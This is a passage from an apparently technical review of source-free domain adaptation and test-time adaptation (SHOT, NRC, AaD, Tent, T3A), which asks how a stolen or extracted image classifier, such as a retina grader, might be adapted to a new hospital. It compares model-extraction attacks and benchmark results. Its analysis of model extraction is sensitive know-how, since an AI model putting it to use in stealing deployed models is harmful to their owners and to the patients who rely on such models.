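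On VisDA, a benchmark for adapting models from computer-rendered objects to photographs, this raised accuracy from 52.4% to 85.1%, compared with 82.9% for SHOT, which uses no stand-in. The advantage over SHOT was larger for three-dimensional shapes, where accuracy rose from 34.9% to 49.7%, compared with SHOT's 41.4%. Tian and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own predictions may work poorly when the two domains are far apart, and that virtual features can help bridge the gap.

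The method was not tested on copies. It also assumes that classes are equally common, giving each the same number of virtual examples, which is risky for the retina classifier. A hospital that screens diabetic patients will probably see many more healthy eyes than severe cases, so matching its scans to a virtual population with a fifth in each grade could push healthy eyes into the diseased grades. In a copy, the templates also summarise the web photographs that the victim happened to assign to each grade.

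Newer methods start with a *diffusion model*, a generator already trained on a huge collection of images to turn noise into pictures. Chopra, Kothawade and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Diffusion-Guided Source Data Generation*, first select target images for which the source model's predictions look reliable, and use them to teach the diffusion model a new "word" for each class. They then adjust the diffusion model to produce images that the source model classifies confidently and that match the source model's batch statistics. The source model labels these images. They also vary the strength of the adjustment to generate domains between source and target, and use them for ordinary adaptation.

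On Office-31, their method reached 93.7%, compared with 76.1% without adaptation and 91.8% for the best listed method that had the real source data. On Office-Home it reached 79.5%. A synthetic source is unlikely to contain more information about the original domain than the real one, so some of the gain probably comes from what the diffusion model had already learned about desks, bicycles and other everyday objects. It may have learned much less about retinal lesions. A copied model adds another problem, because its confidence and batch statistics both steer the synthetic images towards P_Q.

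*Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) argues that the gap between generated source data and the target limits all such methods. It proposes generating extra target data instead. When the model's label for a target image is unreliable, a diffusion model changes the image's content to fit the label but keeps the target domain's appearance. This makes recovering P_Q less important, but the diffusion model must be able to depict the label accurately. For example, it could generate a convincing scan of a grade 3 retina with the wrong lesions.

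### Public images compared with generated ones

A thief copying a model must also find a replacement for P_V, so extraction experiments give some direct evidence about such replacements, but seldom about performance on new data.

*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares several attacks on the same victims. Its own method, E³, queries the victim with ImageNet photographs. E³ uses a language model to find the ImageNet categories whose names are closest in meaning to the victim's class names, and samples more often from those categories.

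| Method | Source of queries | Queries for CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Generator | 20 million | 40.61% | 7.27% |
| IDEAL | Generator | 0.25 million | 65.22% | 19.13% |
| CloudLeak | Altered images | 0.5 million | 87.65% | 53.89% |
| SPSG | Altered images | 5 million | 88.07% | 62.37% |
| Marich | Images selected during the attack | 0.1 million | 90.66% | 69.49% |
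| E³ | ImageNet, chosen by category name | 0.1 million | 94.37% | 72.31% |
| Victim | | | 94.97% | 77.33% |

Public images did far better here than generated ones, with 200 times fewer queries than DFME. But ImageNet is close to the task, since it contains many kinds of dog, bird, ship and truck, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Selecting images by name improved accuracy by only 0.37 points over random ImageNet photographs.

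E³ also trains the copy differently from the other methods, which affects accuracy even when the images come from the same source. Given 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets reached 91.56% and E³ reached 95.48%. E³ with ImageNet photographs also beat Knockoff Nets with the victim's own kind of data, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to image sources alone.

The copy was also less accurate on altered data, dropping from 94.35% to 79.19% when Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the test images. They do not report the victim's accuracy on the noisy images, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the copying.

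Later work has tried to make generators more reliable. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, found that a copy's accuracy can vary widely during an attack, because the generated data change whenever the generator does. In one CIFAR-10 attack, the copy was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. A thief with no suitable test data cannot tell which version to keep. Nguyen and colleagues trained the generator to retain patterns that stay useful from round to round. The copy's accuracy then improved more steadily and reached 85.24%, against 81.82% for the earlier attack with the same number of queries.

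Starting from a diffusion model helps most when queries are scarce. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) compared this approach with DFME, whose generator initially produces noise. After 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the diffusion-based copy agreed with the victim on 41.5% of images, and DFME's copy on 25.1%. By 100,000 queries, DFME was slightly ahead, at 85.2% against 83.1%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the diffusion-based approach kept its lead, at 59.4% against 40.0%.

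These figures for DFME are hard to reconcile with the others. A copy that agrees with an accurate victim 85.2% of the time should be around 80% accurate or more, but Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 40.61% after 20 million queries, and Nguyen and colleagues measured 59.09% after 30 million. In Thesia and Suthar's comparison, DFME beat Knockoff Nets, which used public images, by six points on CIFAR-10 but lost by 15 on CIFAR-100. The case for public images is therefore stronger on tasks with many classes than on CIFAR-10, where the ranking seems to depend on the set-up.

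### How to choose the public images

Someone with the model's weights can select images more precisely than by category name. Tang and colleagues' method, KD³, keeps a public image if the original network and the student being trained are together confident enough about it. The student also reuses the original network's final layer and learns to match the original network's features. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 95.21% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for a student trained on the original data. With randomly chosen images, it reached 90.22%.

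The method uses the model's final layer and features, so it suits someone with stolen weights but not someone who can only query a service for answers. The test was also easier than "webly collected" suggests, because most of the experiments used images from ImageNet, a curated collection, rather than raw search results. Tang and colleagues warn that search results can include cartoon cats and cat food.

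Confidence would be a poor guide for choosing images with the copied retina classifier, because the copy has learned to grade photographs of dogs and furniture and may be more confident about those than about retinas. Selecting the images with the highest confidence would then return more images from P_Q. The stolen victim's confidence at least reflects training on retinal photographs, although networks can also be confident about kinds of images that were absent from their training data.

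Wang and colleagues used the *Fréchet inception distance* to measure how similar several attacks' queries were to the victim's training data. This distance compares the means and spreads of the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A lower score means the sets are more alike. StolenLoRA generates images with a diffusion model from descriptions of the victim's classes, while Knockoff Nets and E³ used captioned web pictures in this test. Each cell below gives the distance, followed by the accuracy of a copy with the same backbone as the victim.

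| Task | Knockoff Nets | E³ | StolenLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.44; 70.95% | 41.57; 71.94% | 2.14; 73.23% |
| Objects | 8.94; 85.69% | 4.29; 82.36% | 5.59; 89.30% |
| Rooms | 22.01; 79.18% | 6.68; 81.43% | 6.93; 82.61% |
| Food | 50.04; 82.53% | 25.51; 79.65% | 19.54; 80.57% |
| Flowers | 55.77; 76.24% | 34.82; 80.67% | 16.63; 87.46% |

DFME's generated queries were very distant, with scores between 179 and 226, and its copies were less than 3% accurate on every task. Among the other methods, distance was a weak guide to accuracy. For birds, StolenLoRA's images were more than 20 times closer than those of Knockoff Nets, but its copy was only 2.3 points more accurate. For food, the most distant of the three sets produced the best copy. The methods also train their copies differently, so distance cannot account for all of the variation in accuracy. The distance does not measure closeness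 to P_T, which is what matters to someone moving the copy to a new hospital.

### When a stand-in helps

Tian and colleagues extend the error bound for domain adaptation to include a stand-in. If P_S is the source, P_R the stand-in and d a distance between distributions, then for a model h

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + d(P_S, P_R) + d(P_R, P_T) + γ,

where γ corresponds to λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The first two terms, with part of γ, limit the model's error on the stand-in. Resembling the source is therefore useful mainly because the model is likely to label such data correctly. The stand-in must also be close to the target, or become close once adaptation has changed the features.

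A stand-in gives the holder something to compare with the target data, so the holder can train the feature extractor to reduce the gap. Adding it does not improve the bound by itself, because for the usual distances, the path from source to target through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct one. L_div compares whole sets of features, so it does not measure whether grade 3 scans end up near grade 3 examples.

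A stand-in for the missing data is likely to help adapt a stolen model if it captures what the victim model learned about retinas and if the new hospital's images differ mainly in something like lighting or camera colour. Aligning the features could then remove that difference without mixing up the grades.

With a copy, a perfect reconstruction of P_Q would make d(P_S, P_R) zero, but the reconstructed data would still be web photographs. L_div would train the copy to give retinal scans the same features as pictures of dogs and furniture, and a scan could receive whichever grade the victim had assigned to the photographs with similar features. Because the stand-in restores the wrong distribution, adapting the copy might be worse than leaving it alone. None of these studies tested this case directly.

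Research on distillation gives the concern some indirect support. *Towards Data-Free Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that students distilled without data are normally tested on the teacher's own kind of data, so their good results do not show how they would perform in a new domain. According to *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021), plain distillation on images from outside the teacher's domain usually fails to produce a comparable student. *Direct Distillation between Different Domains* (2024) reaches a similar judgement about students trained on generated or web-collected images and then used in a very different domain. Tang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *AuG-KD*, attribute the loss to knowledge specific to the teacher's domain, which can mislead the student in a new one.

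The holder of a copied retina classifier would do better to look for public retinal photographs than to reconstruct the queries. Such photographs are closer to both P_V and P_T, although the holder must choose them using knowledge of the task, not the copy. If the copy labels them, its mistakes remain. If they come with doctors' labels, as the public collections used by Boumeshed and colleagues do, they can serve as the source for ordinary domain adaptation. The copy is then only a starting point for training, and a general pretrained network might do just as well.

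## Retraining on the model's own predictions

A stolen model already predicts a label for every scan from the new hospital. Instead of searching for stand-in data, the holder can train the model on these predictions, called *pseudo-labels*. Many of them will be wrong because the model does badly on the new data. Most methods therefore try to correct them before or during training, based on how the new inputs group together in the model's features.

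### SHOT

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduced SHOT (Source Hypothesis Transfer) for image classifiers. SHOT keeps the final layer fixed and retrains only the feature extractor. The final layer's weights still indicate where the features of each class used to lie. If retraining moves each new scan's features to the place for its class, the old final layer will classify the scans correctly.

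Part of the training signal is a loss called *information maximisation*. Let p(x) be the model's probabilities for input x, p̄ the average of those probabilities over all the target data, and H the entropy. The loss is

L_IM = mean of H(p(x)) − H(p̄).

The mean entropy is low when the model is confident about each input. The entropy of the average prediction, known as the diversity term, is high when the model uses all the classes about equally often. A model trained on the diversity term alone could give every scan a probability of 0.2 for each grade, and one trained on the mean entropy alone could confidently give every scan the same grade. With both terms, these useless solutions each have a loss of 0. The lowest possible loss for five grades is −log 5, or about −1.61, and it requires confident predictions spread evenly over the grades.

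Confident and varied predictions can still be wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of an input from the second of five classes, for which the model's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy term would push this prediction towards the first class. SHOT therefore also calculates pseudo-labels from the features g(x):

1. For each class k, average the features of all target inputs, weighting each input by the probability p_k(x) that the model gives to that class. The result is the class's *centroid*, c_k = Σ p_k(x) g(x) / Σ p_k(x).
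2. Label each input with the class of the nearest centroid, measured by the angle between the two lists of features.
3. Recalculate each centroid as the plain average of the inputs that now have its label, and label every input again.
4. Train the feature extractor to predict these labels, while also minimising L_IM.
5. After each pass through the data, start again from step 1.

Step 2 will probably label the input in the example correctly if its features are like those of inputs that the model confidently places in the second class.

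Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately on three benchmarks of everyday objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over classes for VisDA.

| Training signal | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted model) | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Raw predictions as labels | 83.0 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| Centroid labels | 87.6 | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| Entropy term | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
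| Entropy and diversity terms | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Full SHOT | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, the entropy term alone made the model less accurate than it was without adaptation. Adding the diversity term raised accuracy by 15 points, and the centroid labels then added little. The full method, SHOT, beat the best earlier result on Office-Home, 67.6%, which came from a method that used the source data. SHOT did worse than some methods that used source data when the target was one of the smaller sets in Office-31, perhaps because it needs a fairly large number of target images.

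Results varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On VisDA, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 94.9% on knives and from 8.0% to 58.2% on trucks, but fell from 67.6% to 57.3% on cars. A hospital would want to know if accuracy had fallen for one grade of retinopathy, but it could not find out without labels.

Liang and colleagues also trained the original model with later adaptation in mind. For example, they used *label smoothing*, which replaces a label of 100% for one class with slightly over 90% and divides the rest among the other classes. This encourages each class to form a tight cluster. Label smoothing and a constraint on the final layer's weights sometimes lowered accuracy before adaptation, but raised it afterwards. Someone who steals a model's weights can't change how its owner trained it, but a thief who trains a copy can use these techniques from the start, which might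 make the copy easier to adapt.

### Learning from the nearest inputs

SHOT represents each class by a single centroid. Neighbourhood methods instead compare each input with the few others with the most similar features. They depend on the *cluster assumption* that inputs of the same class stay close together in the model's features, even if the shift has moved them to the wrong side of a class boundary.

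Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, checked this on a model moved from artistic pictures to photographs. About 75% of nearest neighbours had the correct label. Their method, NRC, trains the model to give neighbours similar predictions. Its main term is

L_N = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij (p_i · p_j),

where i runs over the n target inputs, j over the nearest neighbours of i, and A_ij is the weight given to each neighbour. The product p_i · p_j multiplies the two predictions class by class and adds the results. It equals the chance that two labels would match if we drew one from each prediction. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when both predictions are certain and agree, so minimising the loss makes predictions both more alike and more confident.

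Two inputs that are each on the other's list of neighbours are more likely to belong to the same class, so NRC gives such pairs a weight of 1 and other neighbours 0.1. It also includes neighbours of neighbours, again at 0.1. One further term keeps each input's prediction close to its current value, and another, as in SHOT, encourages the model to use all classes equally.

The weights were important. On VisDA, treating all direct neighbours equally gave 81.5%, and weighting them raised this to 82.7%. Adding neighbours of neighbours at the low weight raised it to 85.9%, but counting them all at full weight lowered it to 61.2%. A wider neighbourhood includes more inputs from other classes, and the model also learns from their labels.

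A simpler method came from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attracting and Dispersing*. Their method, AaD, adds a term that makes predictions for more distant inputs less alike. For each input i it minimises

L_i = −Σ_{j in C_i} p_i · p_j + λ Σ_{m in B_i} p_i · p_m,

where C_i contains the nearest neighbours of i, and B_i contains all the other inputs in the current training batch. Some inputs in B_i will belong to the same class as i, and the dispersing term wrongly pushes their predictions apart. The attracting term can offset this, and λ usually shrinks during training. The best rate depends on the dataset. On VisDA, accuracy rose from 77.5% with the slowest decay to 88.0% with a much faster one, while Office-Home did best with no decay at all. To choose a rate without labels, Yang and colleagues measured how densely the target data clustered, although a dense cluster can still have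 the wrong label.

The AaD paper also criticises diversity terms like SHOT's for assuming that all classes are equally common, which is rarely true in practice, and says that AaD makes no such assumption. But averaged over many inputs, AaD's dispersing term is proportional to Σ_k p̄_k², the sum of the squared class shares, which is also smallest when the shares are equal. AaD therefore still favours balanced classes, although less strongly as λ shrinks.

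### How retraining can add errors

The cluster assumption implies that inputs in the same cluster share a class, but not which class. The method relies on the model's initial predictions to identify the class.

Suppose that 50 healthy and 50 diseased scans form two separate clusters, and a model labels each scan as healthy or diseased. If it labels 70% of the healthy cluster and 60% of the diseased cluster correctly, its overall accuracy is 65%. Relabeling every scan with the majority prediction in its cluster raises accuracy to 100%. But if the model labels 70% of the healthy cluster and only 40% of the diseased cluster correctly, its overall accuracy is 55%, and the majority prediction in both clusters is "healthy". Relabeling then changes the 20 correctly labeled diseased scans to "healthy", and accuracy falls to 50%.

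The diversity term discourages this result. When the model confidently calls every scan healthy, L_IM is 0, but a confident even split would lower it to −log 2, about −0.69. Training therefore pushes the model to predict "diseased" more often. The predictions easiest to change are probably in the diseased cluster, where 40% of the scans already have that label, compared with 30% in the healthy cluster. This difference also puts SHOT's "diseased" centroid closer to the diseased cluster than the "healthy" centroid is, so if both clusters are tight, the nearest-centroid rule labels all 100 scans correctly.

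This may be how SHOT recovered the knives in VisDA. A model that recognises only 6.3% of knives could still use the label "knife" more often for knives than for anything else. Comparing clusters with each other can then work even when a majority vote within each cluster would fail.

Retraining can also fail more badly. Suppose the model correctly classifies 70% of the healthy scans but only 20% of the diseased ones. It then labels 30% of the healthy scans "diseased", which is more than the 20% of diseased scans it labels that way, so the centroid rule swaps the labels and accuracy falls from 45% to 0%. The swapped predictions are just as confident and evenly split as the correct ones, so L_IM is equally low for both.

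The diversity term can do harm when one class is more common. If 90 of 100 scans are healthy and the model labels all 100 correctly and confidently, L_IM is about −0.33. If it wrongly called 40 of the healthy scans diseased with the same confidence, the split would be even and the loss would improve to −0.69. In practice, a tight cluster is hard to divide without leaving many uncertain predictions, which limits the damage. But at a screening clinic, where most eyes are healthy, the loss would still favour predicting too many severe grades.

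*ProCal* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors remain in an ordinary adaptation task, from artistic pictures to clip art in Office-Home. More than 42% of SHOT's pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, and the adapted model was 57.3% accurate, about the same as its labels. With AaD, every neighbour's prediction was wrong for more than 39% of the images, and final accuracy was 57.9%. SHOT also misclassified about 10% of the images that the original model had classified correctly. Since the original model was 44.6% accurate, SHOT lost between four and five percentage points of accuracy on those images and gained about 17 on images the original model had misclassified.

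### What a less accurate starting point means for a copy

The studies above adapted models that had learned from true labels. What they imply for a copied model is an inference.

In the two-cluster example, majority relabelling raised the overall accuracy of a model that was right on 70% of one cluster and 60% of the other to 100%. A model that was right on 70% and 40% fell to 50% overall. If these models were a victim and its copy, the gap between them would grow from 10 points to 50. But if the copy were right on 60% of each cluster and the victim on 70%, both would reach 100% and the gap would disappear. Retraining tends to make the predictions in a cluster all correct or all wrong, so a copy that is only slightly less accurate than its victim could either catch up or fall far behind.

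Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which will happen. The VisDA model started at 46.6% and reached 82.9% with SHOT, while the Office-Home models started at 60.2% and reached only 71.8%. Within Office-Home, models with lower starting accuracy often gained more but still finished lower. The model adapted from product pictures to clip art went from 40.6% to 54.9%, and the one adapted from photographs to product pictures went from 78.0% to 84.3%. These models were adapted to different target data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting accuracy. A better test would adapt a victim and its copy to the same data.

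Features matter as well as labels. *ViLAaD* (2025), which adds guidance from a vision-language model to AaD, describes AaD as assuming that the source-trained model is a strong foundation for adaptation. A copy of the retina classifier made with web photographs may not be. Its features might group scans by brightness or camera and ignore small lesions, so neighbouring scans would often have different grades. The cluster assumption fits objects such as knives and trucks better than it fits retina grades, which divide a disease that worsens gradually. Even the victim's features may therefore not form five separate clusters.

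The new hospital may also have patients with eye diseases that the model never learned to recognise. Pseudo-labelling would normally assign them one of the existing grades unless the method can reject unfamiliar images. Yang and colleagues tested methods with a rejection rule on Office-Home, including images from classes that the model had not seen. SHOT correctly rejected only 33.9% of these images but was 74.6% accurate on the known classes. AaD rejected 71.9% but was only 58.2% accurate on the known classes. A clinic would have to decide whether it was worse to miss unfamiliar diseases or to make more errors on familiar ones.

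### Pseudo-labels as noisy labels

Many methods for training on imperfect labels, such as those from people or search engines, assume that the correct label is still the most likely one for each input. In *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed that pseudo-labels can violate this assumption. A model that makes a mistake on one input will often make it on every similar input, so nearly all the labels are wrong for some groups of similar inputs.

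Their proof uses two classes whose features follow bell curves. In a simple version, healthy eyes have lesion scores centred on 0 and diseased eyes have scores centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model flags any score above 2. Half of the eyes are diseased. A new camera then adds 1.5 to every score. The model now flags 31% of healthy eyes and misses almost no diseased ones, so about 15% of its labels are wrong. But between scores of 2 and 3.5, more than 90% of the labels are wrong. If a doctor had mislabelled 15% of the scans at random, 85% of the labels would be right at every score.

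Standard remedies include loss functions that reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. These can correct for the doctor's mistakes, because similar scans mostly have correct labels, but not for mistakes between 2 and 3.5, where similar scans have the same wrong label. Yi and colleagues proved that training with several losses of this type would reproduce most of the wrong labels in such a region. When they added the losses to SHOT and NRC, the methods improved only marginally.

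Networks trained on noisy labels often learn a broadly correct rule first and memorise the mistakes later. Yi and colleagues found that this also happens with pseudo-labels, but that memorisation begins after only a few training steps, probably because the labels came from the same network, which can easily reproduce them. A method that corrects labels once per pass through the data therefore acts too late.

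Their solution, which they took from earlier work on noisy labels, is to keep the model close to its early predictions. It adds the term

log(1 − ȳ · p),

where p is the current prediction for an input and ȳ is a running average of its earlier predictions, updated at every step. The term falls as the two become more alike. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, adding this term raised SHOT from 77.7% to 79.7% and NRC from 76.4% to 79.4%. Used without either method, it raised the unadapted model from 61.0% to 73.8%.

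Early learning does not help every class. On VisDA, the early-learning term raised the unadapted model's average accuracy from 46.6% to 74.6%, but accuracy on trucks fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. The supporting theorem covers only two classes, with no more than half of the labels wrong, and its guarantee is strongest when the classes form tight clusters.

A copy can have this type of label noise even before any shift. In the earlier example, the copy's cut-off was 0.4 and the victim's was 0.6, so if the victim was right about the scans in between, all of the copy's pseudo-labels for them are wrong. More unlabelled scans would add more of the same mistakes. Staying close to the copy's early predictions would help only if training briefly moved its cut-off towards the right place, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

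### Results since SHOT

Several recent methods refine SHOT or the neighbourhood methods. ProCal adds the model's current prediction for an input, and the one it made before adaptation, to the predictions for the input's neighbours, and trains the model on the total. Including the old prediction makes the model less likely to forget what it had right. *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Shao, Zhang and Wang, 2025) presents ARFNet, which changes the network to focus on the main object in each picture. It also updates SHOT's centroids gradually to make the pseudo-labels less erratic.

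The table shows accuracy in per cent. Zheng and colleagues supplied the unadapted results, those for models trained with target labels, and the older methods' results on DomainNet-126, a version of DomainNet with 126 classes.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 79.2 | 60.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| SHOT (2020) | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 68.9 |
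| NRC (2021) | 89.4 | 72.2 | 85.9 | 47.2 |
| AaD (2022) | 89.9 | 72.7 | 88.0 | 70.5 |
| ARFNet (2025) | 90.8 | 74.2 | 88.9 | 70.3 |
| ProCal (2026) | 90.7 | 73.8 | 88.6 | 72.8 |
| Trained with target labels | 94.3 | 82.0 | 89.6 | 83.2 |

SHOT gained almost 12 points on Office-Home, and later methods have added only about two more. On VisDA, the best methods are within a point of a model trained with target labels, so there is little room left for improvement. They trail such a model by about eight points on Office-Home and ten on DomainNet-126.

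Many of the newer components add little accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues removed both predictions that ProCal adds to those of the neighbours, average accuracy on Office-31 and Office-Home fell by one point, from 82.3%. When Shao and colleagues trained ARFNet with only the information maximisation loss from SHOT, it still reached 72.1% on Office-Home, slightly better than full SHOT, although this is partly due to the modified network.

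Meng, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported 91.1% on Office-31 and 73.2% on Office-Home in *Energy-Based Pseudo-Label Refining for Source-free Domain Adaptation*. Their method groups the images into clusters and gives each cluster its most common predicted label. It then selects labels using an energy score, log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is high when at least one of the model's raw class scores is high. The cut-off varies by class so that common classes do not crowd out rare ones. Images that fail the test get no label, and the model instead learns to give similar features to two altered versions of each one. However, the paper contradicts itself about whether a low energy score indicates a reliable label, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

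Sutradhar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure for Office-Home, 84%, in *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation*. They used a newer type of network, so the result is not comparable with the others. They also describe their training objective as reducing classification error on the source data, which would mean the method is not source-free.

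Zheng and colleagues measured 47.2% for NRC on DomainNet-126, nearly nine points worse than no adaptation, while Shao and colleagues reported about 68%. Different settings might account for the gap. ProCal itself has four settings, and Zheng and colleagues chose different values for each dataset, based on what they call empirical observations. The holder of a stolen model would have to choose these values without any labels from the new hospital.

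All of these methods started from models trained on true labels. ProCal's anchor helps when the original predictions contain knowledge that adaptation might destroy. If the starting model is a stolen copy, the anchor would also tend to preserve the mistakes the copy made in imitating the victim.

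## Adjusting the model while it is in use

SHOT and the neighbourhood methods retrain a network's whole feature extractor, usually with several passes through stored target data. A clinic may not want to wait to collect this data. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model while it is in use, using the unlabelled inputs it receives, and its simplest forms change only a small part of the network.

### Replacing the stored statistics

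Once training is over, a batch normalisation layer uses its stored mean μ and variance σ² to turn a feature's value z into (z − μ)/σ. If the stored mean is 0 and the variance is 1, a value of 3 stays at 3, which is unusually high. But suppose the new hospital's camera gives this feature a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 across its scans. Normalised with these figures, the same value becomes (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, which is ordinary. The later layers learned from normalised values, so if the layer keeps its stored figures, they would treat the 3 as a sign of something rare when it mostly reflects the camera.

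Replacing the stored figures with those of the incoming batch needs no labels and no training. Small batches give unreliable estimates, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mixed the two:

μ̄ = (N μ_s + n μ_t) / (N + n)

σ̄² = (N σ_s² + n σ_t²) / (N + n)

The subscript s marks the stored figures and t marks those of the target batch. The batch contains n images, and the stored figures are given the weight of N images. If N and n were both 16, the mean in the example would be 1 and the variance 2.5, and a value of 3 would become about 1.26.

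Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when they computed the statistics from all 50,000 images with the same damage, and to 48.6% when they used batches of eight. However, the images in a batch need to share a shift. When they mixed the kinds of damage, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The error rate also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs on which such networks do very badly. They infer that damaged photographs still contain the features the network relies on, whereas on ImageNet-A the main problem is the features themselves.

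A copy's stored statistics describe P_Q, so the copied retina classifier's statistics may not suit retinal scans, even those from the clinics that supplied the victim's training data. Replacing the statistics would correct for both this mismatch and the new camera, so a copy might benefit more than stolen weights would. However, Schneider and colleagues tested only ordinary models, and new statistics cannot give the copy a lesion detector it never learned.

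### Tent

After normalising a feature, the layer multiplies it by a scale γ and adds a shift β. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adjusts these two numbers as well. For each batch, it makes predictions using the batch's own statistics, then changes every γ and β slightly to lower the average entropy of those predictions. The change takes effect from the next batch. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Unlike SHOT, Tent has no diversity term to stop all the predictions from becoming the same.

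Most of the improvement in their tests came from the new statistics. On the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, the new statistics alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found the same pattern. Averaged over all 75 combinations of damage type and severity, accuracy rose by 12.17 points with new statistics and by 13.29 with Tent. On the hardest combination, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 63.73% with new statistics and to 66.96% with Tent.

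Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 cases, and adjusting the statistics alone lowered it in seven. These cases involved mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small (1.14 percentage points for Tent with the mildest brightness change), but someone holding the model without labeled data would not know that adaptation was unnecessary.

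Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested EATA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain or repetitive inputs. It gained 12.25 points, almost exactly as much as updating the statistics alone, perhaps because it skipped so many inputs. EATA also penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. Guha Majumdar and Saha identified those parameters using 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which someone with only a stolen model would not have.

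Wang and colleagues report one clear failure. Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when they moved a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Low initial accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the model tested on images with impulse noise started with a similar error rate and recovered well. New statistics had already made most of that model's predictions correct before Tent began to sharpen them. If the statistics do not help much, Tent makes the model more confident in predictions that are mostly wrong. Either outcome is possible for a copy made with web photographs.

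### Moving the class templates

The last of the three adjustments leaves the feature extractor unchanged and replaces the final layer's weights, which serve as a template for each class. *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) describes the best-known version, T3A. T3A starts a collection for each class with the class's original weights, scaled to length one. It adds each new input's features to the collection for the predicted class and uses the collection's average as the new template. T3A favours inputs with low-entropy predictions, which are more likely to be right.

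Suppose a model uses two features, and its templates are (1, 0) for healthy and (0, 1) for diseased. A scan with features (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 for healthy and 0.6 for diseased, so the model labels it healthy. At the new hospital, the scans that the model labels diseased with the most confidence have average features of (0.6, 0.8). If this average replaces the diseased template, the same scan scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for diseased, and its label changes to diseased. This is an improvement if the new camera has shifted the features of diseased scans in that direction. But if the confident predictions were wrong, the diseased template moves towards healthy scans.

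Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment on copied models, as the last step of their extraction method E³. Their *test-time distribution alignment* uses the rule

w_i ← (1 − α) w_i + α Σ_j f_e(x_ij),

where w_i is the template for class i, f_e is the feature extractor, and the x_ij are the k lowest-entropy inputs that the copy has assigned to that class. They set α to 1, so the old weights drop out completely. A class that the copy never predicts would then have no inputs from which to build a template. At a screening clinic, this could happen to the most severe grade.

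The adjustment raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.02 points, and by 0.07 points when the victim was a larger network. On pictures with added Gaussian noise, accuracy rose by 0.52 points, from 79.19% to 79.71%. The reported spread of those two results was about 0.85 points, more than the gain. The spread may mainly reflect differences between copies, so each copy could still have improved by about half a point, but Zhu and colleagues do not report each copy's gain.

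Even a reliable gain here would be weak evidence that the adjustment helps at a new hospital. Noisy CIFAR-10 pictures show the same objects in the same proportions, so adding noise is only a mild change of domain. The adjustment was also meant to make the copy behave more like the victim, but the test measured accuracy rather than fidelity.

New batch statistics might have helped the copy more than updating the templates. They raised the accuracy of Guha Majumdar and Saha's ordinary model on noisy pictures by 26 points on average, although that model started lower and had more to gain. The copy was a ResNet-18, which normally has batch normalisation layers, so its holder could try both adjustments. Updating the templates adds only about 1% to the time each prediction takes.

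### Results on natural shifts

Most of this research uses artificially damaged data, which *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes as a limit on what is known about realistic conditions. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, instead moved models between three collections of faces gathered and labelled in different ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

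| Trained on → used on | Unadapted | Tent | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet → RAF-DB | 72.16 | 74.83 | 74.28 |
| AffectNet → FERPlus | 58.79 | 60.12 | 66.33 |
| RAF-DB → AffectNet | 49.49 | 49.00 | 49.14 |
| RAF-DB → FERPlus | 74.54 | 74.91 | 75.64 |
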